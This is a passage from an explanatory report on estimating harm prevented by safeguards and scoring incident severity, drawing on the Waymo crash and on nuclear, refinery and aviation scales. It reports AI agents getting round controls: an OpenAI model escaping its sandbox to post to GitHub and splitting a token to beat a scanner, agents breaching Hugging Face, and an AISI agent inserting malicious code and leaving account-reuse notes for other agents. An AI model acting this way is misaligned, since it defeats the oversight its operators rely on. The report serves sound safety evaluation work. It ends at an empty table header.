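Classifying outcomes only as severe harm or no severe harm is crude, and researchers have recently refined the method. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, prove the tightest possible bounds for outcomes with any number of levels, so a reviewer could use grades such as none, minor and severe. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how partial knowledge of the causes can narrow the range.

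### Dividing credit between overlapping filters

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, and each success does one unit of harm. The developer has two independent filters, each of which stops 90% of attempts. With both filters on, 10 attempts succeed. With one, 100 succeed, and with none, all 1,000 do. Removing one filter therefore adds 90 units of harm, while removing both adds 990. If the reviewer credits each filter with the 90 units that its removal alone would add, the credits total 180, and the other 810 units of prevented harm go uncredited.

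The usual remedy is a Shapley split, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. The reviewer imagines adding the filters one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. A filter that comes first stops 900 attempts, and one that comes second stops another 90. Each filter is therefore credited with 495 attempts, and the two shares add up to the 990 stopped in total.

This is fair in the limited sense that identical filters get equal shares, the shares add up to the whole amount, and the order of the filters doesn't matter. It is a reasonable way to divide a bonus between the two teams that built them. But a manager who drops one filter to save money should expect 90 more harms, not 495, so the shares don't work as a forecast. They also don't match what each filter did, since the logs would show the front filter stopping about 900 attempts and the one behind it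 about 90.

A team can also game the split by installing an exact copy of its own filter and counting it as a third safeguard. The copy stops nothing new, but the team's share rises from 495 to 630. The other team's share falls to 360, although its filter works as well as before.

The figures also depend on the filters being independent. If both missed the same 100 attempts, removing either alone would add no harm, and removing both would add 900. The Shapley split would still give each filter 450. Reviewers should therefore test safeguards together as well as separately, especially when they share a component, as OpenAI's network isolation and separation between agents did in July 2026.

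### Simulation: Waymo's crash in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road from between stopped cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

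By that baseline, the car's driving system reduced the impact speed by at least 8 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times as much energy as one at 6 mph. Waymo called the reduction a demonstration of the "material safety benefit" of its technology.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, rejects the baseline. He argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the comparison should be with a careful and competent driver who adapts to visible risks. Such a driver would have slowed down before the child appeared, because it is normal for children to run out between cars at school drop-off. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

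Braking equally hard over the same distance takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed, whatever speed it starts at. The Waymo slowed from 17 to 6 mph, a reduction of 17² − 6² = 253. By this rough calculation, a car doing 15 mph would have stopped before it reached the child with the same braking, since 15² is only 225. A car doing 25 mph would have hit her at about 19 mph.

Those two speeds correspond to speed limits near the crash. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the limit was 25 mph at the crash site, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

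| Baseline | Speed before braking | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| A driver at the legal limit who brakes like the Waymo | 25 mph | About 19 mph |
| A car that doesn't brake | 17 mph | 17 mph |
| Waymo's fully attentive human | 17 mph | About 14 mph |
| A cautious driver who brakes like the Waymo | 15 mph | No impact |

The actual impact speed was under 6 mph, so the prevented harm is positive for the first three baselines and negative for the last. The rows for 25 and 15 mph are only illustrations, because they assume constant braking and ignore the child's own movement. But they suggest that driving two miles per hour slower might have prevented more harm than the car's fast reactions did.

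Waymo's model is more demanding than a company might choose if it only wanted to look good. Waymo's blog post does not name the model, but it is probably NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that no real driver performs at this level, since everybody looks away sometimes. The model also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, which a human can't do. In reconstructions of real fatal collisions, it prevented 84% of the serious injury risk for the driver who had to respond.

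But the model covers only how a driver responds to another road user's surprising move. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) explains that researchers often struggle to decide when to "start the clock" on a driver's reaction. Koopman's objection amounts to starting it earlier, when the school and the double-parked cars come into view. A model of reactions can't address that objection, however attentive its imaginary driver is. *Better Than Whom?*, a Changing Lanes newsletter article on these benchmarks, also treats Koopman's careful driver as a stronger standard than a driver who is merely always attentive.

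The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 28 January, according to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). It set out to examine whether the car had exercised appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, including how the system treats speed limits, and what Waymo did after the impact. The NTSB's account, published in March, confirms the 17 mph figure but gives no impact speed and no comparison with a human driver. The board had not yet determined the cause.

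### Replay: rerunning past failures

When an AI agent misbehaves in software, its developer can rebuild the setting and run the agent again with different safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports such a test of an internal model that can work by itself for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, staff told the model to post some results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and published the results on GitHub. In another session, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces later.

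OpenAI paused access to the model, then built a monitor that follows whole sessions instead of single actions and can interrupt them. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. It found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. After restoring limited access, OpenAI saw no serious circumvention for several weeks.

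Replay's advantage over simulation is that the failures are real. But OpenAI gave no rates, and it acknowledges that a rerun may not produce the same misbehaviour, because models behave partly at random and the rebuilt environment is imperfect. The choice of sessions therefore matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of attempts at some task, and testers replay only the sessions in which it did. Misbehaviour will fall from 100% to about 30% even if they change nothing. Similarly, if testers pick sessions that the old monitor missed, it would probably catch some of them on a second try.

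A fairer test would replay each environment many times with the old safeguards and many times with the new ones, using the same version of the model. It would also include failures that the designers had not seen when they built the monitor, since a safeguard should do well on the failures it was built to catch.

The severity ratings need checking too. One of the misses that OpenAI rated as minor was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. If that was the reason for the low rating, OpenAI credited its safeguards with preventing harm that was avoided by luck.

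### A guardrail that was off

OpenAI's claim about the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 concerns safeguards that the company had left off for its hacking tests. The reviewer therefore starts instead with the observed harm and estimates how much smaller it would have been with the safeguards on.

OpenAI supports the claim with several tests. The systems that screen its public products for dangerous hacking would have flagged the agents' outputs in the exercise as unsafe. In "preliminary experiments", the standard instructions and software of Codex, its coding product, could cut the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the baseline. Also in preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each session tested. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than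 a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The first result is less impressive than it sounds because the exercise consisted of hacking tasks, so a filter that detects hacking should flag well-behaved agents too. Blocking everything the filter flagged would have prevented the attack only by preventing the test as well. A more useful baseline is a test that still measures hacking skill but stops agents that leave the permitted area. The experiments with the Codex instructions and the reviewing model come closer to this because they concern out-of-scope or dangerous actions.

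An alert is also worth only as much as the response to it:

harm averted = chance of an alert × chance that somebody then stops the run × harm still to come

If an alert is 95% likely and staff stop the run after half of alerts, the safeguard averts a little under half of the remaining harm. OpenAI's staff had not stopped the tests after a real alarm on 27 June, so the chance of a response was clearly below 100%. OpenAI's new rule about pausing after serious alarms is a separate safeguard and should get separate credit.

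*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, agrees with OpenAI that reasonable monitoring would have caught the attack, including the monitoring that OpenAI routinely applies to its public products. But it objects to OpenAI describing such measures as reducing misalignment, because they treat the symptoms without changing the model's tendencies. The independent investigation is less helpful because, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it focused on how the agents worked together.

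### Asking experts

Sometimes a rerun is impossible or too dangerous. For example, nobody should restart the UK AI Security Institute's agents to find out what they would have done on the real internet after the shutdown. The remaining method is expert elicitation, which means asking informed people for estimates in a structured way.

The reviewer first needs a question with a definite answer, such as "How many outside systems would the agents have compromised in the following week?" Each expert answers alone, so that the most senior person doesn't sway the others. Each gives a low, a middle and a high estimate, with a 5% chance that the true number is below the low estimate and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. The experts then compare their reasons and may revise their estimates.

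Suppose three experts give middle figures of 0, 2 and 40. Asking why they disagree is more useful than taking the average, 14, which none of them believes. Perhaps the expert who answered 40 expects the agents to publish malicious code straight to a public software library, as one did in a separate Anthropic test, while the others expect the agents to keep submitting code to projects whose maintainers check it. The reviewer can then look in the agents' transcripts for signs of either plan.

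Experts tend to make their ranges too narrow. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that checks for this by including questions whose answers the organiser already knows. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, that expert's opinion gets less weight. For AI incidents, the test questions could come from past cases that the experts haven't read about. There may not be many good test questions yet, and experience with last year's models may not help much with this year's.

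### What makes the estimates unreliable

All of these methods are less reliable when attackers adapt. If a filter stops 90% of attempts, an attacker who can make 22 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of getting through at least once. With two independent filters, the attacker needs about 230 attempts, which an automated agent can easily make. In the two-filter example, all 1,000 attempts might have come from one attacker who needed to succeed only once. Ten succeeded, so in that case the filters only delayed the attack, and the figure of 990 prevented harms would be meaningless.

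Replaying old transcripts has the same weakness, because an agent that meets a new obstacle may change its plan. OpenAI's long-running model did so when it split the access token, and the company warns that such models can learn an approval system's blind spots. Testers should let attackers study the safeguard and try repeatedly. They should report how many attackers succeed and how long they take, instead of the share of attempts blocked.

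Rare disasters cause a different problem, because the estimate can depend mostly on a probability that is hard to measure. Suppose that without a safeguard an incident would probably have cost $10,000, but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing $1 billion. The expected loss is about $1.01 million, nearly all of it from the unlikely disaster. If the chance is really 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is about $110,000. We can't easily distinguish these two probabilities by testing. After 1,000 runs with no disaster, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000.

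A single figure for prevented harm is then mostly a guess about the disaster. The reviewer can more honestly report the ordinary loss and the disaster separately, with a range for the disaster's probability. They can also report how close the incident came to disaster, much as nuclear regulators do for near misses at reactors.

The most obvious objection is that the people making these estimates often benefit from them. Waymo calculated how much worse a human driver would have done than its own car, and everyone who wrote the paper on its human model worked for Waymo. OpenAI tested its own guardrails and rated the severity of what they missed. Even without inventing anything, either company could have made its result too favourable through its choice of baseline.

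One reply is to choose the baselines before an incident. Waymo published its human model in 2022, more than three years before the crash, so it did not design the model to excuse this crash. But choosing a model in advance doesn't help if the company can still decide when to mention it. It would be better for the company to commit to publishing the same comparisons after every crash above a certain severity, including comparisons with both a careful driver and an attentive one.

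Outsiders also need the inputs, because peer review of a general model doesn't check what Waymo entered for this crash, such as the moment when the child became visible. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should share its video, which would show what the child was doing before she emerged. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that California's motor vehicle department and highway patrol reviewed the incident with the company. That is some outside scrutiny, but weaker than having an independent team rerun the calculation with its own assumptions.

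Outside checks can also continue after a company announces a repair. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* explains that the agency wants to know whether the fix worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said it had fully installed the new software. This doesn't prove that the fix failed, since the cars may have met many more school buses after that date. To estimate what the fix prevented, NHTSA would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after the fix.

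## Severity scales that count the safeguards left standing

Estimates of prevented harm are uncertain. The nuclear, chemical and aviation industries partly avoid this problem by also looking at an event's margin, meaning how close it came to the worst credible outcome. A reviewer can often judge the margin by checking which safeguards were still working, without estimating how much harm they prevented.

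A severity scale based only on observed harm would miss many of the events that worry these industries most. A reactor could run for a month with all its emergency generators broken and never need them. Nobody would be hurt, but a power cut during that month might have caused a disaster.

### Counting layers at nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to tell the public how serious an event was. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". Three Mile Island is rated Level 5 and Chernobyl Level 7.

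The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) has reviewers rate three things separately and keep the highest rating: the effect on people and the environment, the damage to radiation barriers inside the plant, and the loss of "defence in depth", the nuclear industry's term for layered safeguards. The defence-in-depth rating measures the safety margin that remained. It cannot go above Level 3, because it covers events that only made an accident more likely.

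For most facilities other than running reactors, the reviewer works out how bad the outcome would have been if every safeguard had failed, counts the independent layers that remained, and looks up the level:

| Independent layers left | Worst outcome at Levels 5–7 | Worst outcome at Levels 3–4 | Worst outcome at Levels 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
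| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The reviewer can then add one level if several safeguards could have failed from the same cause, if procedures were inadequate, or if the event exposed a poor safety culture. The total still can't exceed the maximum for that kind of facility.

In the database case, the permission check failed but two layers remained. One was the alarm and the engineer who answered it, and the other was the backup. If the reviewer puts the loss of every record in the middle column, the event is Level 1. If the agent could have deleted the backup too, only one layer remained and the event is Level 2, even though the company lost the same 100 records.

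The rules for counting layers are strict. Two warning signals that run through the same interlock count as one layer, while two full-size pumps count as two unless they depend on the same support system. An alarm counts only if staff can and will respond to it quickly enough. OpenAI's monitoring on 27 June 2026 would not have counted, because staff let the run continue.

For running reactors, the reviewer asks whether anything challenged the safety systems, how often such a challenge is expected, and how much of the protection against it was working. In one of the IAEA's worked examples, ice partly blocked a plant's water intake, and one reactor ran for about an hour with none of its on-site backup generators available. The outside grid kept working during that hour, but the event was still rated Level 3 because a plant can be expected to lose outside power at some point and nothing on the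 site could have coped with the loss. The reactor did lose outside power little more than an hour later, but by then two of the four generators were running again.

INES also prevents a good emergency response from lowering the rating of a serious failure. For large releases, the reviewer rates the accident by the amount of radioactive material that escaped instead of the doses people received, because a prompt evacuation can keep doses low after a very bad accident. An AI equivalent would rate a password leak by the number of passwords leaked, even if every owner changed theirs in time.

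### Calculating how close a reactor came

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses probabilities to estimate how close each event at a power plant came to damaging the reactor's core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts make these estimates from the plants' reports.

If something disturbed the plant, such as a power cut, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the core would have been damaged given the disturbance and whatever was already broken. If equipment was broken but never needed during that time, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

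Suppose a plant has a 1 in 400 chance of losing outside power in any month. It has two emergency diesel generators, each of which independently fails to start one time in 50. If neither generator works, operators restore power too late one time in ten. The chance of core damage from a power cut is then:

- both generators available for the month: 1/400 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1 in 10 million
- one generator broken for the month: 1/400 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1 in 200,000
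- one generator broken and a power cut actually happens: 1/50 × 1/10 = 1 in 500

The NRC calls an event a "precursor" if its score is at least 1 in a million, and a "significant precursor" if it is at least 1 in 1,000. For disturbances, the precursor threshold can be higher at some plants, to screen out routine shutdowns. The broken generator alone is therefore a precursor. If there is also a power cut, the event becomes a significant precursor, with a score about 400 times as high, even if the other generator starts and people notice only a flicker.

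The real models are far more detailed. A contractor fully reviews 100 to 200 plant reports a year and screens out about 85% of all reports. For events that need detailed analysis, an analyst adapts a computer model of that plant to match what happened, including what operators could have done to recover. A second analyst checks the work, and the company that runs the plant gets 30 days to comment on any precursor.

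The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio received the NRC's highest score since the 1980s, tied with a 1991 event. In 2002 inspectors found that nozzles in the reactor vessel's lid had cracked and that leaking coolant had corroded the lid. Debris could also have clogged the emergency cooling system, and its high-pressure pumps might have failed when needed. No accident happened, but the NRC estimated that these faults together had raised the chance of core damage by 6 in 1,000. Another NRC programme scores each of an operator's failings separately, so it can miss the danger of several faults existing at once.

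Most precursors are much milder. The NRC's list for 2024 includes a failed gasket on an emergency generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York, a problem that lasted 195 days. The problem received a "White" rating, which means the added risk was between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000.

The programme can compare events this finely because it has a large record. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that analysts evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Of these, 262 passed the 1 in a million threshold, and 26 passed 1 in 1,000. In a more recent decade, the NRC documented 138 precursors.

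### Counting demands at refineries

Oil refineries and chemical plants have a simpler measure that needs no model of the plant. The American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 754 (API RP 754) sorts safety indicators into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 count releases of material, with the more serious ones in Tier 1. Tier 3 includes "demands on safety systems", which are times when a relief valve, automatic shutdown or similar device had to act. Tier 4 covers how well the site is run, including whether inspections are on schedule.

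To calculate the Tier 3 figure, a site counts the activations in its logs, excluding tests and planned shutdowns. A relief valve that opens at the right pressure may have prevented an explosion, but the site still counts the activation because the pressure should not have risen so far. The same activation can therefore be a reason to credit the valve in a postmortem and a warning about everything upstream of it.

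An AI developer could similarly count emergency shutdowns. Routine filter blocks would be a poor choice, since public products probably produce so many that the total would mostly reflect how many people used them. But counting shutdowns doesn't show how many safeguards were left. The UK AI Security Institute's shutdown within an hour and OpenAI's after five and a half hours would each count as one. The count also leaves out danger that no safety system detects, as in the three days before the institute's alarm.

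### Aviation's two questions

Airlines receive many reports of minor events and need a quick way to decide which to investigate. An industry working group called Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) developed a method for this, known as Event Risk Classification. The ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), guidance from a panel of the UN's civil aviation agency, describes its two questions:

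1. If this event had escalated into an accident, what would have been the most credible outcome?
2. How effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that accident?

For the second question, the reviewer ignores barriers that had already failed, but includes the one that stopped the event. The two answers lead to a number in the ARMS group's matrix:

| Most credible outcome | Effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
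|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic accident | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major accident | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An airline can add up the scores to see whether risk is rising. According to ICAO, the method is less subjective than an ordinary risk matrix, because the event has already happened, so nobody has to guess how likely it was. Reviewers still have to judge how good the remaining barriers were.

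The European Union has a more prescriptive version. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) directs national aviation authorities to score the risk rather than the actual outcome. The assessor picks the worst likely accident and assigns a letter based on that accident and the number of possible deaths. "X" usually means that more than 100 people could have died.

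The assessor then works through eight barriers in a fixed order, each with a fixed weight. The weights are 5 for sound design of aircraft and equipment, 2 for planning, 3 for procedures, 2 for human awareness, 3 for warning systems, and 1 each for late recovery, protection once an event has occurred, and the low energy of some accidents. The assessor identifies the barrier that stopped the event and adds its weight to the weights of the later barriers that remained. Earlier barriers get no credit. A table converts the total into a digit from 0, for no barriers left, to 9.

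Suppose two airliners are on a collision course until an onboard warning tells one to climb and the other to descend. The warning system contributes 3 and the chance of a last-second swerve contributes 1. The total of 4 converts to a digit of 2, so the score is X2, in the red "high risk" band, with a numerical value of 10,000. If a controller had noticed the problem before the warning sounded, human awareness would have added 2, making the score X3, in the yellow band, with a value of 1,000. The scheme therefore gives a lower risk value when a problem is caught early, because more barriers remain.

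The protection barrier includes "providence". An assessor who assumes that luck might have kept the airliners apart can raise the original total from 4 to 5, which also changes the score from X2 to X3. A barrier the assessor only assumes was still there counts as much as one the assessor knows was there, so one unsupported assumption can make an event look ten times less serious.

The two aviation methods are also based on slightly different accidents, since ARMS uses the most credible outcome and the European scheme uses the worst likely one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) gives a procedure for converting ARMS scores into European ones.

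### Scoring the AI Security Institute incident

The ARMS matrix can be applied to the UK AI Security Institute's incident of July 2026, in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, but only as an illustration. ICAO notes that the method was not designed for use outside aviation, and that users first need a model of the barriers in their own field, which AI testing does not have.

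For the first question, suppose the most credible bad outcome was that the project accepted the code and it then compromised the computers of people who installed it. The ARMS rows refer to deaths, injuries and damaged aircraft, so any translation is debatable, but "major accident" seems a reasonable match.

The second question has at least two defensible answers.

- **Limited (21 points).** Several planned safeguards remained after the agent ignored its training and instructions. The project's maintainer had to approve the change, GitHub isolated its automated checks, and the institute's general monitoring was running and did raise an alarm.
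- **Not effective (500 points).** The ARMS group reserves this column for events in which only luck, or exceptional skill that nobody is trained or required to have, prevented the accident. The student who spotted the code had no duty to look at it, and the maintainer had read the student's warning before rejecting the change.

The score rises by a factor of almost 24, although the observed harm and the known facts are the same. If the reviewer rates the possible outcome as catastrophic, the two scores become 102 and 2,500. One event at 500 adds more to an annual total than 23 events at 21, so a disagreement over a single incident could change whether the institute's year looks safe or alarming.

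The main disagreement is over whether the maintainer would have caught the code without help. AISI's view that the margin was narrow supports the higher score, but "not effective" seems a little harsh, because the maintainer's review was a real and planned check. "Minimal", worth 100 points, may be the fairest choice. A reviewer could narrow the range by looking at how the maintainer had handled earlier suspicious changes. Without such evidence, publishing both scores and the assumption that separates them would be better than publishing 100 alone.

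### What the AI criteria measure

Proposed severity scales for AI mostly grade incidents by harm. The OECD, for example, distinguishes AI incidents, serious AI incidents and AI disasters by how much harm occurred. Its definitions of hazards, which cover potential harm, don't depend on how many safeguards were left.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a fuller set of criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. A reviewer works through eight criteria in order:

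1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is the incident within scope? (Existing rules might exclude military uses, for example.)
3. Did it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, or a developer losing control? If so, the reviewer escalates it even without confirmed harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, the reviewer assesses them together.
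5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach one of the top two of five severity levels?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a way of failing that could affect other systems or countries?

The result is "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer help) or "discard". When the researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents, five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

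One of the two alerts concerned an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got in within three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at severity 2 to 3, but the potential harm at 4 to 5 if an attacker had found the database first. The incident met the near-miss criterion, but would have seemed less serious on a harm scale alone.

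None of the eight criteria, as summarised in the paper, counts the safeguards that remained. The near-miss criterion concerns whether the same failure could happen elsewhere, which helps in deciding whom to warn but doesn't show how many safeguards were left. A near miss can be rated an alert whether three more safeguards would have stopped it or only luck did. The institute's incident would probably be at least an alert, because other testers gave agents similar freedom. A reviewer who decided that the institute had lost control of its agents might escalate it under the third criterion. In either case, the rating would be the same whether a well-tested filter or a passing student had stopped the code.

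Asking about the remaining layers could make the near-miss criterion more informative, but it would not help with every AI harm. Gomez and colleagues also consider psychological harm from chatbots, which builds up over many conversations and has no clear beginning or end. ICAO lists a similar limitation of ARMS, which assumes that accidents follow a linear chain of events. When there is no single moment when a safeguard stopped the harm, there is nothing obvious to count. For these cases, Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate of harm.

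### Whether the scales would work for AI

The methods differ greatly in the data they need.

| Method | What the reviewer supplies | Result | Are probabilities needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC precursor analysis | The event and a detailed plant model | A probability of core damage | Yes |
| INES for running reactors | How often the challenge is expected, and how much protection was working | Level 0–3 | Only broad frequency bands |
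| INES for other facilities | The worst outcome and the number of independent layers | Level 0–3 | No, but each layer should be reliable |
| API RP 754, Tier 3 | A log of activations | A count | No |
| ARMS | Two ranked judgements | 1–2,500 | No |
| European aviation scheme | The likely accident, possible deaths and the state of eight barriers | A letter and a digit | No, because the weights are fixed |
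| Gomez and colleagues | Answers to eight criteria | Escalate, alert or discard | No |

Precursor analysis would be the hardest to copy, because nobody has reliable failure rates for most AI safeguards. Even the simpler INES table assumes that a layer fails only about once in 100 times it is needed. To be 95% confident that a safeguard is that reliable, a tester would have to see it work about 300 times in a row under realistic conditions, but the institute's whole exercise had 122 runs.

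Failure rates in those runs also differed between models. By AISI's counts, the training meant to keep a model within bounds failed in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (about 3%). AISI recorded no failures in the 44 runs with the other five models. By the INES standard, a reviewer should not count Mythos 5's training as a layer in tests like these. But AISI warns that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is in other conditions.

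Even these percentages are calculated as if the runs were separate trials, which they were not. One agent left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One failure may therefore have made others more likely.

Safeguards can also fail together. If two independent layers each fail once in 100 times, both should fail at once about once in 10,000. But if a tenth of the first layer's failures have a cause that also disables the second, both fail about once in 900. A monitor and an agent built on the same model might share a weakness, much as two of OpenAI's controls shared a server. Under INES, reviewers either merge dependent layers into one or raise the rating by a level. In one of the IAEA's worked examples, a tiny leak in an emergency cooling pipe would have been rated Level 1, but is raised to Level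 2 because the other emergency pipes had similar defects. Reviewers of AI incidents could adopt this rule without knowing any probabilities.

Neither nuclear scale was designed for deliberate attacks. The IAEA excludes malicious acts from INES, and the NRC leaves security reports out of its precursor programme. An AI agent, unlike a corroding pipe, may look for a way around the next safeguard. The European aviation scheme does include security breaches among its accident types, but its fixed weights can't show whether an attacker has learned to defeat a particular barrier.

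Developers also change models faster than they can build up failure records. The NRC can use data from decades ago because many reactors run for decades with much the same equipment. A developer who spends a year measuring how often a model's training fails may have replaced the model by then. Failure rates for backups, shutdown procedures and human review should stay valid longer, since these safeguards don't depend entirely on the model. Developers could start collecting those rates now, provided they retest the safeguards whenever a more capable model arrives.

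For now, ranked judgements are more realistic than calculated probabilities. The reviewer has to say which safeguards remained and how good they were, and someone else can challenge the answer. The uncertainty remains, since "not effective" still scores about 24 times worse than "limited" in the ARMS matrix when the likely outcome is a major accident. Two reviewers could score the same incident separately, and any large gap between their scores would show which safeguard most needs testing.

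Scores like these are better for deciding which incidents to investigate first than for ranking companies. The IAEA warns against using INES to compare the safety of facilities or countries, partly because they report minor events differently. AI companies also differ in how much they report, so the company with the worst total might just have looked harder for incidents than the others.

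## Public incident databases and legal reporting duties

Outsiders can score an incident or learn from the safeguards that contained it only if they hear about it. The public mostly hears about incidents through databases that draw on news stories and submissions, while regulators also receive reports that companies must file by law. Both sources capture harm that happened much better than harm that a safeguard prevented.

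### How the databases find and code incidents

Sidhu and colleagues compare how the main databases define and collect incidents. In the table, AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies.

| Database | Source of events | What qualifies | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Public submissions, which editors review | "An alleged harm or near harm event" involving AI | Several taxonomies of causes and harms |
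| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Stories in reputable news media | Actual harm (an incident) or potential harm (a hazard) | Type of harm, severity, industry and other categories |
| AIAAIC Repository | Public submissions and media coverage | Events that become public and cause harm, or could | Sector, technology, purpose and type of harm |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AIID's reports | Whatever the AIID has admitted | Five taxonomies, which a language model applies |

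All four can include near misses, but only after someone makes them public. If an alarm stops a company's AI agent after four minutes and a backup restores everything, journalists have no story and the company has little reason to publicise the incident. The July 2026 incidents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and OpenAI are exceptions, because both organisations published detailed accounts.

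Totals from different databases are hard to compare. If one faulty model gives the same dangerous advice to 500 people, an editor could count one incident or 500. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. A total may also rise only because more people are submitting reports, which the AIID encourages with a leaderboard.

None of the coding schemes has a field for which safeguards worked or how much harm they prevented. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes, though nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. One covers a system's goals, methods and technical failures. Another, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, covers harms and separates those that have occurred from those that may yet occur. With CSET's scheme, a coder could record that an agent nearly wiped a customer database, but not that an alarm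 prevented it. A reader might find the alarm mentioned in the news stories attached to the entry, but couldn't search for such cases or count them.

### Machine coding compared with human coding

The MIT tracker uses a language model because the AIID receives more reports than people can carefully classify. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two human experts on ten incidents. The experts classified each incident separately, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final answer. The tracker's team scored each model against those answers.

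For ratings with a natural order, such as severity, the team used a measure called quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (squared disagreement observed ÷ squared disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Before their discussion, the two experts' agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, meaning their squared disagreements were 69% as large as expected by chance. Their agreement on the EU AI Act's risk tiers was higher, at 0.56.

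Several models matched or beat the experts' level of agreement on severity, the cause of the harm and the broad type of risk. The risk tiers were much harder, and four of the eight models scored below zero on them. After the team added five clarifications to the instructions, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on all five taxonomies. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer to the same question 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the least consistent, Haiku 4.5.

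This evidence is encouraging but weak. With only ten incidents, changing one answer moves some scores by ten percentage points, and the team tested its instructions on the same incidents it had used to improve them. The comparison also slightly favours the models. The experts' score measures how well their first answers agreed with each other, while a model's score measures how well it agreed with the answer the experts reached after discussion. That answer probably contains fewer mistakes than either expert's first attempt, so a model no better than one expert could still score higher. MIT plans a larger study, with some incidents held back for testing.

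MIT also plans to reclassify the whole AIID, and adding a category for safeguards at that point would take little extra work. But the model can only use what the reports contain, and a news story about a chatbot's bad advice seldom mentions the filter that caught most of it. Raters might also disagree, since two experts reading the same reports differed widely on the severity of the actual harm and would probably differ more on harm that never occurred.

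### The legal duties in December 2026

Companies know more about their own safeguards than journalists do, so mandatory reports could fill some of these gaps. Four sets of rules matter most for AI developers.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
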